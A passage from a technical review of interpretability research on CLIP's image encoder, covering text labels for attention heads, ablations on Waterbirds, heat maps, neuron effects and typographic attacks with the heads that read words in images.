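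where r is the part of the direction still unexplained and S is the set of concepts already chosen. The first term rewards a close reconstruction, and the second rewards concepts that resemble those already chosen. After each choice, COMP recomputes all the weights and does not allow negative ones.

The concepts come from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph with 1.35 million entries. Although the pool and the procedure are both different, many of the results match TextSpan's:

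| Head | TextSpan, from outputs | SITH, from weights |
|---|---|---|
| L20H4 | A pair of subjects, a trio of friends | "two girls", "comedy duos" |
| L21H11 | Cyprus, Seoul, the Arizona desert | "surf culture", "southern california" |
| L22H3 | Legs, a jacket, a scarf | "classic pants", "shirt arm" |
| L22H7 | Winter, spring blooms, autumn leaves | "late december", "winterwear" |
| L23H11 | The letters N and J, "A fin", "Unusual angle" | Individual letters such as C, M and S |

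For L23H11, SITH's analysis of the weights gives a clearer interpretation than TextSpan. TextSpan's list has two letters and three unrelated phrases, whereas SITH's strongest writing directions each match a letter, and the images closest to them have those letters in their watermarks. SITH also separates the members of a group, with different directions for red, purple, blue and orange in the colour head L23H8.

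This agreement answers much of the objection for heads with clear roles, because their labels hold when the pool changes and don't depend on which pictures went through the encoder. The evidence is not fully independent, since both methods use CLIP's text encoder to place words in the space. Gentile and colleagues describe their method as data-free, although it reduces the modality gap by subtracting an average image embedding computed from a dataset of 12 million captioned pictures.

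The objection holds for other content, such as nudity and violence. TextSpan's pool has no descriptions of either, so TextSpan cannot label a head with them. Gentile and colleagues used ConceptNet, which includes such terms, and found directions that match them. ConceptNet also reconstructed the directions more closely than three smaller pools, including TextSpan's, in every comparison. The closer reconstruction is weaker evidence, because a search through 1.35 million vectors will find a close match for almost any target, even a meaningless one.

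SITH's labels may also make some directions seem more unified than they are. GPT-5-mini rated COMP's concept sets as coherent, but COMP selects for coherence. A standard algorithm without that criterion reconstructed the directions well but often picked largely unrelated concepts. Even COMP's sets contain odd entries. Gentile and colleagues call the direction that L23H8 reads most strongly "yellowish", but its highest-weighted concept is "ground zeroes".

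A label also describes only one end of a direction. When u · z is negative, the head writes the opposite of v, so a direction labelled "red" can also move the embedding away from red. The head's learned weights don't show how often it uses a direction, because that depends on the attention weights and on what the tokens contain.

SITH's reconstructions were closest in layer 23 and got worse towards layer 20, much as TextSpan's lists do. Gentile and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, earlier heads may handle simpler visual features that a pool of mostly high-level concepts describes poorly. Second, the projection into the shared space was trained on the final state of the class token, but information may take a different form a few layers earlier. If the second reason is right, some heads that look incoherent may be passing usable information to later layers in a form that captions can't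 describe.

The same kinds of head appear in other models. Gentile and colleagues found colour heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, and location heads in ViT-H/14 and in MobileCLIP, which was trained differently. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 on flowers, pets or birds hardly changed the directions its heads write.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended text-based decomposition to other vision transformers. An image encoder trained without captions has no text encoder, so labelling its heads with text requires first mapping its vectors into a space shared with text. The accuracy of that mapping limits the accuracy of the labels.

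### Removing the location heads

If a head represents location, removing it should reduce the influence of location on the model's answers and leave other abilities mostly intact. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often mistakes a landbird on a water background for a waterbird. Researchers usually measure performance on this dataset by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

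They went through the TextSpan lists by hand, marked every head that seemed to represent a geographical location or a kind of place, and replaced the direct contributions of these heads with their averages. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

| Accuracy in the worst group (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
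| Intact model | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Best of five random ablations | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads ablated | 57.5 | **72.9** | 43.3 |

Heads chosen by label gained more than the random control sets in all three models, but the control's gains were not negligible. In ViT-L/14, the best random set gained 10.0 points, compared with 25.2 for the location heads. In ViT-B/16, it gained 6.7 points, more than half of the location heads' 11.9. Part of the improvement in the two smaller models therefore didn't depend on the labels.

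Taking the best of five makes this a demanding control, since it picks out a lucky draw, and a lucky draw may well have included location heads. The results for the separate groups in ViT-L/14 are better evidence that the labels are right:

| Group | Intact (%) | Location heads ablated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 66.2 | 77.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.7 | 72.9 |
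| Landbirds on land | 94.8 | 94.9 |

Accuracy rose by 11.6 and 25.2 points in the two groups with misleading backgrounds and barely changed in the two with helpful backgrounds. If the ablation had also removed much information about the birds, accuracy should have fallen in the groups with helpful backgrounds. The results were less clear for the larger ViT-H/14, where accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3% and worst-group accuracy rose by only 6.1 points.

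Gentile and colleagues repeated the test on ViT-L/14 with single directions instead of whole heads. GPT-5-mini rated how closely each direction's concepts related to background or location, and the researchers switched off every direction rated 3 or higher out of 5. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Switching off the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1% on average over five runs, so a typical random removal doesn't help, and the earlier control result was probably due to lucky draws.

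In the same comparison, setting the outputs of TextSpan's location heads to zero gave 68.0%, slightly less than the finer method. The original experiment reached 72.9% by replacing those outputs with their averages, so the replacement value mattered more than whether the method edited heads or directions.

Editing directions chosen by the same labelling procedure had almost no effect on unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues suppressed or reversed the directions labelled with concepts related to violence, sexual content and similar categories, then tested whether an unsafe query would retrieve the corresponding safe item. With unsafe captions as queries, the corresponding safe image appeared among the top ten results in 29.3% of cases before the edit and 29.5% after it. With unsafe images as queries, the rate for safe captions rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained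 for this purpose, scored 46.3% and 62.3%. The labels may still be accurate. Removing a correctly labelled direction doesn't guarantee that the concept is removed, since unsafe content could reach the embedding by many other routes.

### Finding heads from the model's mistakes

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) choose heads without using labels. They object that TextSpan's lists take a lot of work to read and that two people may interpret the same list differently. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, takes pictures with misleading backgrounds and compares those the model gets wrong with those it gets right.

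For each picture, the method takes the dot product of every head's contribution with each of the two class captions, "waterbird" and "landbird", and marks the head with the largest difference in favour of one class. It then calculates the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers in which each head is marked. A head with a clearly larger share among the wrong answers counts as spurious, and one with a clearly larger share among the right answers counts as a class head. In ViT-L/14, this selects one spurious head and two class heads.

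The correction has two parts. The method replaces the spurious heads with their averages, as before. To strengthen the class heads, it has GPT-4o list visual differences between the two kinds of bird, embeds each pair of contrasting features and takes the difference as a direction u. It then doubles the part of each class head's output z that lies along u:

$$z \leftarrow z + \frac{z\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

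Yeo and colleagues call this "knowledge injection." Their starting accuracies differ from those of the original Waterbirds experiment, so the numbers below are comparable only with one another.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Heads chosen with TextSpan ablated | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Spurious heads ablated | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
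| Class heads strengthened | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both corrections | **73.3** | **74.6** | **71.3** |
| Both corrections, random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Most of the gain comes from strengthening the class heads. Ablation alone does about as well as using TextSpan's labels in two of the models. It does ten points worse in ViT-L/14, where it removes only one head and other heads presumably still carry the background. The full method's advantage over TextSpan is therefore not evidence that it finds the harmful heads more reliably. The full method also chose its heads using Waterbirds pictures with known backgrounds, which TextSpan did not use. With backgrounds predicted by the model instead, the full method still reached 75.5% in ViT-L/14 but only 61.8% in ViT-B/16.

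The correction's effect depends on which heads receive it. Strengthening the whole image embedding in the same way left ViT-L/14 at 45.2%, almost where it started, while strengthening the two class heads raised it to 72.9%. The whole embedding includes the background heads' contributions along the same directions, so doubling everything probably strengthens the misleading part as well.

Results on a second dataset, CounterAnimal, limit what one can conclude from Waterbirds. CounterAnimal contains real photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass, and the model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Ablating the heads chosen with TextSpan lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5%, and the other two models also lost accuracy. Locate-Then-Correct improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points, using the spurious heads it had found on Waterbirds. Heads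 labelled "location" may carry other information that helps to tell 1,000 classes apart but isn't needed to choose between two kinds of bird.

Yeo and colleagues also argue that a "location" label can cover two different functions. When they searched for heads that help ViT-B/16 classify the background itself, the top head was not the one that had caused the mistakes about birds. Ablating this background head damaged background recognition much more than ablating the bird-error head did. They conclude that the bird-error head encodes the association between background and bird, rather than the background alone. An analysis of which caption words the heads responded to supports this, since the bird-error head gave weight to words for both birds and backgrounds. For gender, however, both searches led to the same heads.

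Labels and behaviour also agree closely for gender. Yeo and colleagues used generated pictures of people at work to look for heads behind gender bias, then ablated those heads in a different task, retrieving portraits for prompts such as "a photo of an evil person". They scored the gender imbalance among the top 1,000 portraits, where lower is better. Ablation lowered the score from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B/16 and from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L/14. Ablating heads chosen by reading TextSpan's lists instead gave identical scores in both models, which suggests that the two methods picked the same heads or nearly the same ones.

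### Searching for harmful heads

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* presents a way to select heads without considering what they represent. Its method, the Attention Ablation Technique (AAT), searches all the layers for a set of heads whose suppression improves the match between pictures and captions.

AAT suppresses a head by multiplying its attention to every patch token by 0.1 and rescaling the weights so that they add up to one. If the class token gave itself a weight of 0.2 and the patches 0.8, the weights become about 0.71 and 0.29, so the head still passes on some of the image. Unlike the Waterbirds ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues, the suppression also affects later layers.

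The search uses 1,000 image–caption pairs. One version is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidate sets of heads and adds random changes. It scores each set by how much more similar the captions are to their own images than to the most similar wrong ones. The other version gives every head a suppression factor and trains these factors with CLIP's own loss. This takes minutes, while the genetic algorithm takes up to three hours.

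The genetic algorithm suppressed 31% of the heads in ViT-B, 34% in ViT-L (about 130 of 384) and 40% in ViT-H. The suppressed heads were more common in the early and late layers than in the middle. With these heads suppressed, all three models were better at finding the right picture for a caption on MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. Mean recall, the average success rate within the top 1, 5 and 10 results, rose from 58.9% to 61.5% in ViT-B and from 63.7% to 66.1% in ViT-L. When the algorithm was run again with ImageNet-style captions included, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

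The paper's headline gain of 11.1 points comes from Chinese-CLIP, a separate family trained on Chinese captions. The OpenCLIP models improved by 0.6 to 2.7 points on MS COCO. These gains are unlikely to be due to the particular 1,000 pairs used in the search, because they also appeared on Flickr30k, another photograph collection.

A third of the heads can thus make a model worse overall at matching photographs to captions without being useless. In one of the Chinese models, recall was highest when suppression left a tenth of the attention to the patches, and it fell when less remained. Which heads are harmful also depends on the type of image. On ReCoS, a retrieval benchmark with several kinds of image, suppressing the heads selected by the genetic algorithm raised ViT-B's average for natural images from 74.8% to 77.4% but lowered its score on pictures of computer code from 27.7% to 20.3%.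 The search had used only everyday photographs, so its selection didn't account for heads that matter for pictures of code. The score for reading text in natural images rose from 77.0% to 81.3%, so a general loss of reading ability doesn't explain the drop on code.

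## How does information travel from image patches to the class token?

Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) also grouped the contributions c by patch instead of by head, which gave them a heat map for any caption without further training. The map shows which patch tokens the late heads copy from, but not how the information got into those tokens. Researchers have since studied how it got there through neurons, gradients and swapped activations.

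### A heat map for any caption

To score patch i, add up its contributions c through every head and layer and take the dot product with the caption's embedding t:

$$s_i(t) = t\cdot \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{i,l,h}$$

Over all tokens, these scores add up to the attention layers' entire direct share of the similarity.

Some patches score highly for almost every caption. Gandelsman and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average map over all the ImageNet class descriptions. Because dot products are linear, that is the same as replacing t with its difference from the average description, t̄:

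$$h_i(t) = (t-\bar t)\cdot \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{i,l,h}$$

Suppose a patch of grass scores 0.004 for "dog" and a patch with the dog's ear scores 0.005 (invented values), so they look nearly equal on the raw map. If the grass averages 0.004 over all classes and the ear 0.002, subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of 0 and 0.003, and only the ear stands out. The corrected map therefore depends on which classes are in the average. Similarly, subtracting the map for one caption from the map for another shows which caption scores higher in each area.

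### How well the maps find objects

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the main object. They scored the maps in three ways, the first two of which use a threshold to separate object from background. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on the correct side. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the area the two cover together. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels, without a fixed threshold. The decomposition beat the six other methods tested, including a widely used one that Chefer and colleagues published in 2021.

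Later methods have outperformed it. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues got better results with maps made from MLP neurons. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the decomposition but gave more weight to heads whose maps overlap the object. Setting those weights required labelled outlines, which the original method does not need. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, achieved a larger improvement by using Flux instead of CLIP. Flux is an image generator in which words and patches share attention layers. They added tokens for concepts such as "cat" and "sky", which take in information from the patches without affecting them, and compared the attention outputs of patches and concepts.

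| Method | Model | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues, as tested in 2023 | CLIP | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Decomposition by position, 2023 | CLIP | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Neuron maps, 2024 | CLIP | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |
| Reweighted heads, 2025 | CLIP | 78.79 | 60.22 | 84.86 |
| ConceptAttention, 2025 | Flux | **83.07** | **71.04** | **90.45** |

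Two more papers also use image generators. *RefAM* (2025) reports better results than ConceptAttention, and *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) reports results that match or beat the previous best, with a large gain in mAP.

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little here. Helbling and colleagues report 79.70% pixel accuracy for Chefer's method on CLIP, ten points higher than the 2023 figure and well above the decomposition. Their figures for the decomposition match the 2023 ones to the last digit, but their figures for the other older CLIP methods all differ. They probably copied the decomposition figures and reran the other methods. If so, their ranking compares results from different set-ups.

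The benchmark is also a weak test of whether a map explains a caption's score. Most of its pictures show one central object, and DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, reaches an mIoU of 69.44% with attention maps that take no caption as input. On photographs with several kinds of object, which a map must separate, the decomposition scored 38.10% and ConceptAttention scored 51.39%.

### One head and one patch at a time

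Before they are summed, the contributions c give a separate map for each head, like the one that linked the geolocation head's "Paris" direction to the Eiffel Tower. For each head, Gandelsman and colleagues drew two maps, one for the description with the largest coefficient and one for the description with the most negative coefficient. In their examples, the highlighted regions matched the descriptions.

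*TraceCLIP* (2026) uses the same terms to describe individual parts of an image. It adds up each patch's contributions over the heads of a layer, and the result can be compared directly with captions. A patch token's own state is less convenient for this because CLIP's training never compares it with text.

### What a patch token holds when a head reads it

All these maps attribute a token's contribution to its position in the grid. But by the last few layers of ViT-L/14, the token has been through about twenty rounds of attention and may hold information from anywhere in the image.

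*FlowCut* (2025) concludes that the class token acts as a relay, collecting information from across the image and passing it back to the patches. In early layers, patch tokens attend mostly to their neighbours and to the class token. In deeper layers, they attend to distant patches, and their attention converges on the same few tokens that the class token attends to most. These attention patterns are indirect evidence. A direct test would block the patches from attending to the class token and check what information they lose.

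*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) trained linear probes to predict ImageNet classes from the tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 at every layer. In the middle layers, the class token did worse than the average ordinary patch token, and it moved ahead only in the final layers. If the class token relays information in the middle layers, that information is probably not a good summary of what the picture shows.

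Vision transformers tend to turn a few patch tokens into high-norm tokens, whose states are unusually large. These tokens hardly represent their own patch and seem to store information about the whole image instead. They can also become attention sinks. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* replaced them with nearby normal tokens in the final layers, which raised the share of correct first results in retrieval on MS COCO from 35.3% to 37.5% in one direction and from 56.1% to 57.7% in the other. The sinks had therefore been drawing the class token's attention away from useful content elsewhere. In a heat map, such a token can appear as a bright spot on an empty wall. Kazmierczak and colleagues smooth out these spots with a median filter before weighting the heads.

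### From a neuron through the later heads

Much of what the late heads copy comes from MLPs. An MLP has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number for a token and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the token's state. Any later head can copy what a neuron adds to the patch tokens. Gandelsman and colleagues use "second-order effect" to mean the part of a neuron's contribution that reaches the embedding through those heads.

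Let p be the activation of neuron n in layer l on token i, and w the vector it writes. With the attention weights α and value-output matrices of the later heads, the second-order effect is a sum over all later layers l′, heads and tokens:

$$\phi_n^{l} = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\right)$$

The first bracket depends on the picture, and the second contains only trained weights. Suppose, again with invented values, that a neuron has an activation of 2 on a patch showing a wheel, and two later heads give that patch attention weights of 0.3 and 0.1. If the vectors in the second bracket have dot products of 0.5 and −0.2 with the caption "car", the neuron adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.26 to the caption's score.

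In experiments on OpenAI's 12-layer ViT-B/32, mean-ablating the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer together reduced ImageNet accuracy most for layers 8 to 10, which come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron matters for few images, since mean-ablating its effect on all but the roughly 2% of images where it is largest barely changed accuracy. Approximating each neuron's effect with a single direction, scaled for each image, also kept accuracy close to that of the full model.

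| Layer 9, all neurons mean-ablated | ImageNet accuracy afterwards (%) | Variance along one direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects only | 29.6 | 48.2 |
| Neurons' outputs, with later layers rerun | 52.3 | 11.0 |

The researchers attribute the gap in accuracy to self-repair, which can happen only when the later layers are rerun. The 29.6% therefore measures how much of the intact embedding came along this route, not what would happen if layer 9 stopped working. The 52.3% is closer to a measure of how much the model depends on the layer.

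Labelling each direction with a sparse combination of texts showed that many neurons mix unrelated things. One neuron's list includes a stretch limousine, a yacht and a cabriolet. Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to make the model misclassify images, which is a stronger check than inspecting examples. They looked for words that important neurons associate with the wrong class, had a language model write image descriptions containing those words, and generated pictures from the descriptions. For dogs and deer, the classifier mislabelled an average of 22.7 of 100 pictures, compared with 0.3 when they chose neurons at random and 3.3 when they chose words only by similarity to the classes. For the other four pairs of classes, it mislabelled between 5 and 8.

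For segmentation, they averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the class name. These maps covered more of each object, whereas the decomposition tended to pick out its most distinctive parts. Perhaps the heads copy mainly from those parts even though the neurons respond to the whole object.

The formula for the second-order effect treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how a neuron can change the queries and keys of later heads, and therefore which tokens they attend to. It also leaves out any route that passes through another MLP.

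### Neuron–head pairs in CLIP's ResNets

OpenAI's other image encoders are ResNets, which are convolutional networks. Each residual connection ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the output is no longer a sum over layers. Only the last step, attention pooling, can be decomposed. It averages the image tokens into a class token, which then attends to all of them in a single attention layer. Unlike a vision transformer's class token, this one is absent from the earlier layers, so it cannot relay information between image tokens.

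Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split the embedding into pairs of one final-layer neuron n and one pooling head h:

$$r^{n,h} = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^{h}\, z_{i,n}\Big)\, W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

Here z is the neuron's activation at position i, and W is the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the neuron. Replacing each neuron-head pair's contribution with a single direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while using one direction per neuron lowered it to 66.9%. The first result follows from the formula, although the paper presents it as a finding. The bracketed term is a single number and the row is fixed, so each pair can only contribute along one line. A neuron combines the rows of many heads in proportions that change from image to image, so a single direction can't fully capture its contribution.

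The sparsity of the pairs is an empirical finding and does not follow from the algebra. Keeping the most important 20% of pairs and averaging out the rest lowered accuracy by only about 5%, and the same pairs tended to matter across the dataset.

Some neuron-head pairs respond to a narrower concept than the neuron alone. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, while its pairing with head 21 responds most to butterflies on clothing, judging from the pictures. The automatic text labels for the pair were "butterfly", "roses" and "grizzlies", which did not include clothing, and the pair's direction was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". Many pairs still mix several concepts.

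Multiplying neuron maps by head maps gave an mIoU of 26.2% on PASCAL Context, a test with many classes per image. Head maps alone reached 24.7%, neuron maps alone reached 16.5%, and the best earlier method on the same ResNet reached 22.8%. All of these scores are well below the 40.1% reported for a vision transformer. Bu and Gandelsman also found that the attention sink in these ResNets is always the last image token, regardless of what the image shows there.

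### Maps from gradients

A gradient measures how the similarity score would respond to a small change in an internal value. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, use it to weight the channels c of the last attention layer:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\, v_{i,c}\Big)$$

S is the similarity score, o is the layer's output for the class token, v is the value vector of patch i, and λ is a weight for the patch's position. If λ were the real attention weight and the heads stayed separate, this would closely resemble the decomposition restricted to one layer. The gradient would also include the attention output's effect through the final MLP, which the decomposition counts separately.

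But Grad-ECLIP changes both the attention weights and the number of heads. The original weights gave maps that were too sparse, so the method sets λ to the similarity between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It also runs the attention layer with one large head instead of the usual twelve, because the maps from the original heads also highlighted some of the object's surroundings. Zhao and colleagues prefer the cleaner single-head maps, but the maps from the original heads are closer to what CLIP computes, which matters when tracing information through the model.

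The main test of Grad-ECLIP deletes pixels in order from the brightest on the map to the darkest, then inserts them in the same order, and records ImageNet accuracy at each step. The average gap between the two accuracy curves was 0.137 for Grad-ECLIP and 0.070 for the next best method, CLIPSurgery. This is good evidence that the highlighted pixels affect the answer. The comparison doesn't include the decomposition, so it can't show whether Grad-ECLIP or the decomposition is more faithful.

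Zhao and colleagues warn that a map can locate objects well without being faithful to the model. The brightest point of the Grad-ECLIP map lay on the object in 89.0% of pictures, against 57.6% for CLIPSurgery, but CLIPSurgery had higher pixel accuracy (75.5% against 70.6%). In a small study, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without the maps and 80.0% with them, but everyone did the pictures without maps first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

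### What a bright patch proves

In the decomposition, a bright patch shows that late heads copied something from that token that raised the caption's score, but the thing in the caption may be elsewhere in the picture or absent from it. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared CLIP's scores for parts of objects, such as a bird's beak, on pictures of the same class with and without the part visible. For birds, the average scores were 15.58 with the part and 15.61 without it, while a different class without the part scored 12.73. The score depended far more on the kind of bird than on whether the part was visible, although the pictures without the part included more close-ups, which may have raised their scores. Since the map divides up that score, a map for "beak" can be bright when no beak is visible. Reweighting the heads helped only a little. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,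 the reweighted version detected the parts at 0.53 to 0.60 in three datasets, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 for the plain decomposition.

*Where To Look?* (2026) applied causal tracing to individual tokens in CLIP's image encoder. Over 100 samples, a token's effect on the similarity score barely correlated (0.062) with how much its patch overlapped the box around the target object. One token had an effect of 0.718 but an overlap of 0.049. The overlap measure exaggerates the mismatch because it divides the shared area by the combined area, so a patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size scores just 0.05. The low correlation is consistent with information moving between patches, but a count of influential tokens inside and outside the box would be more convincing.

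Swapping tokens between pictures can show when information moves out of an object's patches. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* tested this in a counting model. One layer at a time, it copied an object's patch tokens from a run on a picture with two objects into a run on a picture with one. In the early layers, the object's own patches still determined the count. The same test in CLIP, using a caption's score instead of the count, would show at which layer an object's information no longer depends on its own patches. A heat map of the late heads cannot show this, because those heads receive tokens that earlier layers have already changed.

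## Which heads read words written inside an image?

Words inside images are convenient for tracing information through CLIP because researchers can compare the same photograph with and without an added word. They have used such comparisons to find word-reading heads, which copy rendered text into the class token. These heads lie in the second half of the image encoder, and removing fewer than 30 of them restores most of the classification accuracy lost to a misleading word. There is weaker evidence about exactly what these heads copy.

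### Typographic attacks

OpenAI's researchers noticed early on that CLIP learns to read words in images. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons in one of CLIP's ResNet image encoders and found many that respond to the same concept in several forms. One neuron responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Because such a neuron responds to both a thing and its written name, writing the name on something else should mislead the model.

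OpenAI's summary of the work describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI called such manipulations typographic attacks and noted that they require only pen and paper.

The researchers measured how often the attacks succeed by writing the same text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In their example, the top class for a picture of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the picture, "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5% and "pizza" rose to 83.7%.

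| Target class | Text added | Images reclassified as the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 95.4 |
| Great white shark | shark | 62.2 |
| Siamese cat | meow | 46.5 |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 36.4 |

The success rates in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* are for texts the researchers chose because they seemed effective, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. "Trash" and "meow" are not the names of the target classes, so an attack can work through a word's associations and not only its spelling. The text encoder played no part in these results, because a linear classifier trained on the image features made the predictions.

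*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, notes that newer robot-control models use SigLIP instead of CLIP, but that SigLIP is also vulnerable to typographic attacks.

### Separating words from objects in the embedding

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggested that CLIP confuses words with objects because they often appear together in its training data. Packaging, shop signs and labels usually name what they are attached to.

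The first test measured whether the image encoder links a written word to its meaning. Using only this encoder, CLIP matched photographs with pictures of class names in plain lettering. It picked the right word for 15.6% of photographs of scenes and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with less than 0.3% for guessing. A second test used strings of random letters that the model had almost certainly never encountered. Given a picture of such a string, CLIP found the matching caption among 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real words. CLIP can therefore recognise a spelling that has no meaning, which suggested that its processing of spelling and meaning might be separable.

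To separate them, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix W that projects CLIP's 512-number embeddings into a smaller space. One version, "forget to spell", moves the embedding of a photograph with an added word towards that of the same photograph without it, and away from that of the word. The other, "learn to spell", does the opposite. A penalty of ‖I − WWᵀ‖ keeps the rows of W close to orthogonal, so that W mostly selects existing directions without distorting the space. Without the penalty, ImageNet accuracy under "forget to spell" fell to 12.9%.

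| Accuracy (%) | Original CLIP | "Forget to spell" | "Learn to spell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 56.7 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet photographs with an added word | 33.0 | 40.6 | 0.1 |
| Matching pictures of real words to captions | 76.3 | 1.4 | 91.9 |

Spelling worked best with only 64 dimensions. The team also took 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading handwritten labels. "Forget to spell" raised accuracy on these photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%, although it was trained only with computer-generated text.

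Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by six points, although the paper describes the separation as clean. Some of that loss may come from halving the number of dimensions. A projection of the final embedding also cannot show how information about the words got there, because the embedding already combines the outputs of every layer. Finding the responsible components requires measurements inside the encoder.

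### When the class token can tell words apart

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, made those measurements in five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to the billion-parameter ViT-bigG. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random position on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each picture then had two labels, one for the object and one for the word. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the class token for each label.

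The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe stayed poor through the first half of the network, then improved sharply, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models. The word probe only had to distinguish 100 class names in three fonts, so the timing of its improvement is more informative than its final accuracy. Word information reaches the class token over a few layers in the second half of the network, whereas object information builds up throughout.

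The probes tested only the class token, so the network may start processing letters before this rise. The patch tokens may have held the word for several layers before a few heads copied it to the class token, which would fit the abrupt rise.

Hufe and colleagues also compared probe accuracy before and after each attention and MLP step. Accuracy generally rose after attention and fell after the MLP. The architecture partly explains the rise, since image information can enter the class token only through attention. An MLP could still have made that information easier for a linear probe to extract, but the MLPs mostly made it harder.

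A second measurement on ViT-B shows a similar pattern. The researchers counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation in the class token across images. The number tended to rise after attention and fall after the MLP, most clearly in layers 3 to 7. They conclude that the MLPs compress or discard information. Near the end of the model, however, two MLPs raised the number and the last attention layer lowered it sharply.

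### A score for attention to words

Since attention brings the words in, Hufe and colleagues looked for heads whose attention concentrates on them. Let A be the attention weights that the class token gives to the patch tokens in head i of layer l. The typographic attention score is

$$T_{i,l} = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} A_{i,l,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{i,l,t}(x)}$$

The numerator sums over the patches that contain added text, the denominator sums over all patches, and the outer sum runs over the pictures x. Dividing T by the number of pictures gives the average share of a head's patch attention that goes to text. If the class token puts 0.6 of its attention on itself, 0.3 on text patches and 0.1 on other patches, the share is 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

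The formula leaves out the class token's attention weight on itself. A head that puts 0.96 there, 0.03 on text patches and 0.01 on other patches also scores 75%, although its weights on text are ten times smaller. The score therefore measures how a head divides attention among the patches, not how much attention they receive in total.

To calculate the score, the researchers took 10,000 photographs with little or no writing from the website Unsplash and added words at the bottom centre, in the lowest two rows of patches. ViT-B/16 has 14 rows, so a head that spread its attention evenly would put about 14% of it on these two. Most heads in ViT-B showed no preference for the text region. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe improved sharply only after the layers that contain these heads, and the larger models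 showed a similar pattern.

The words were always at the bottom, so a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would also score highly, even if it didn't respond to text. The next stage guards against this by using pictures with words at random positions and measuring classification accuracy instead of attention.

### Building the circuit

Hufe and colleagues call the set of heads they remove a typographic circuit. Their search is greedy, meaning that it considers one head at a time and never revisits a decision:

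1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
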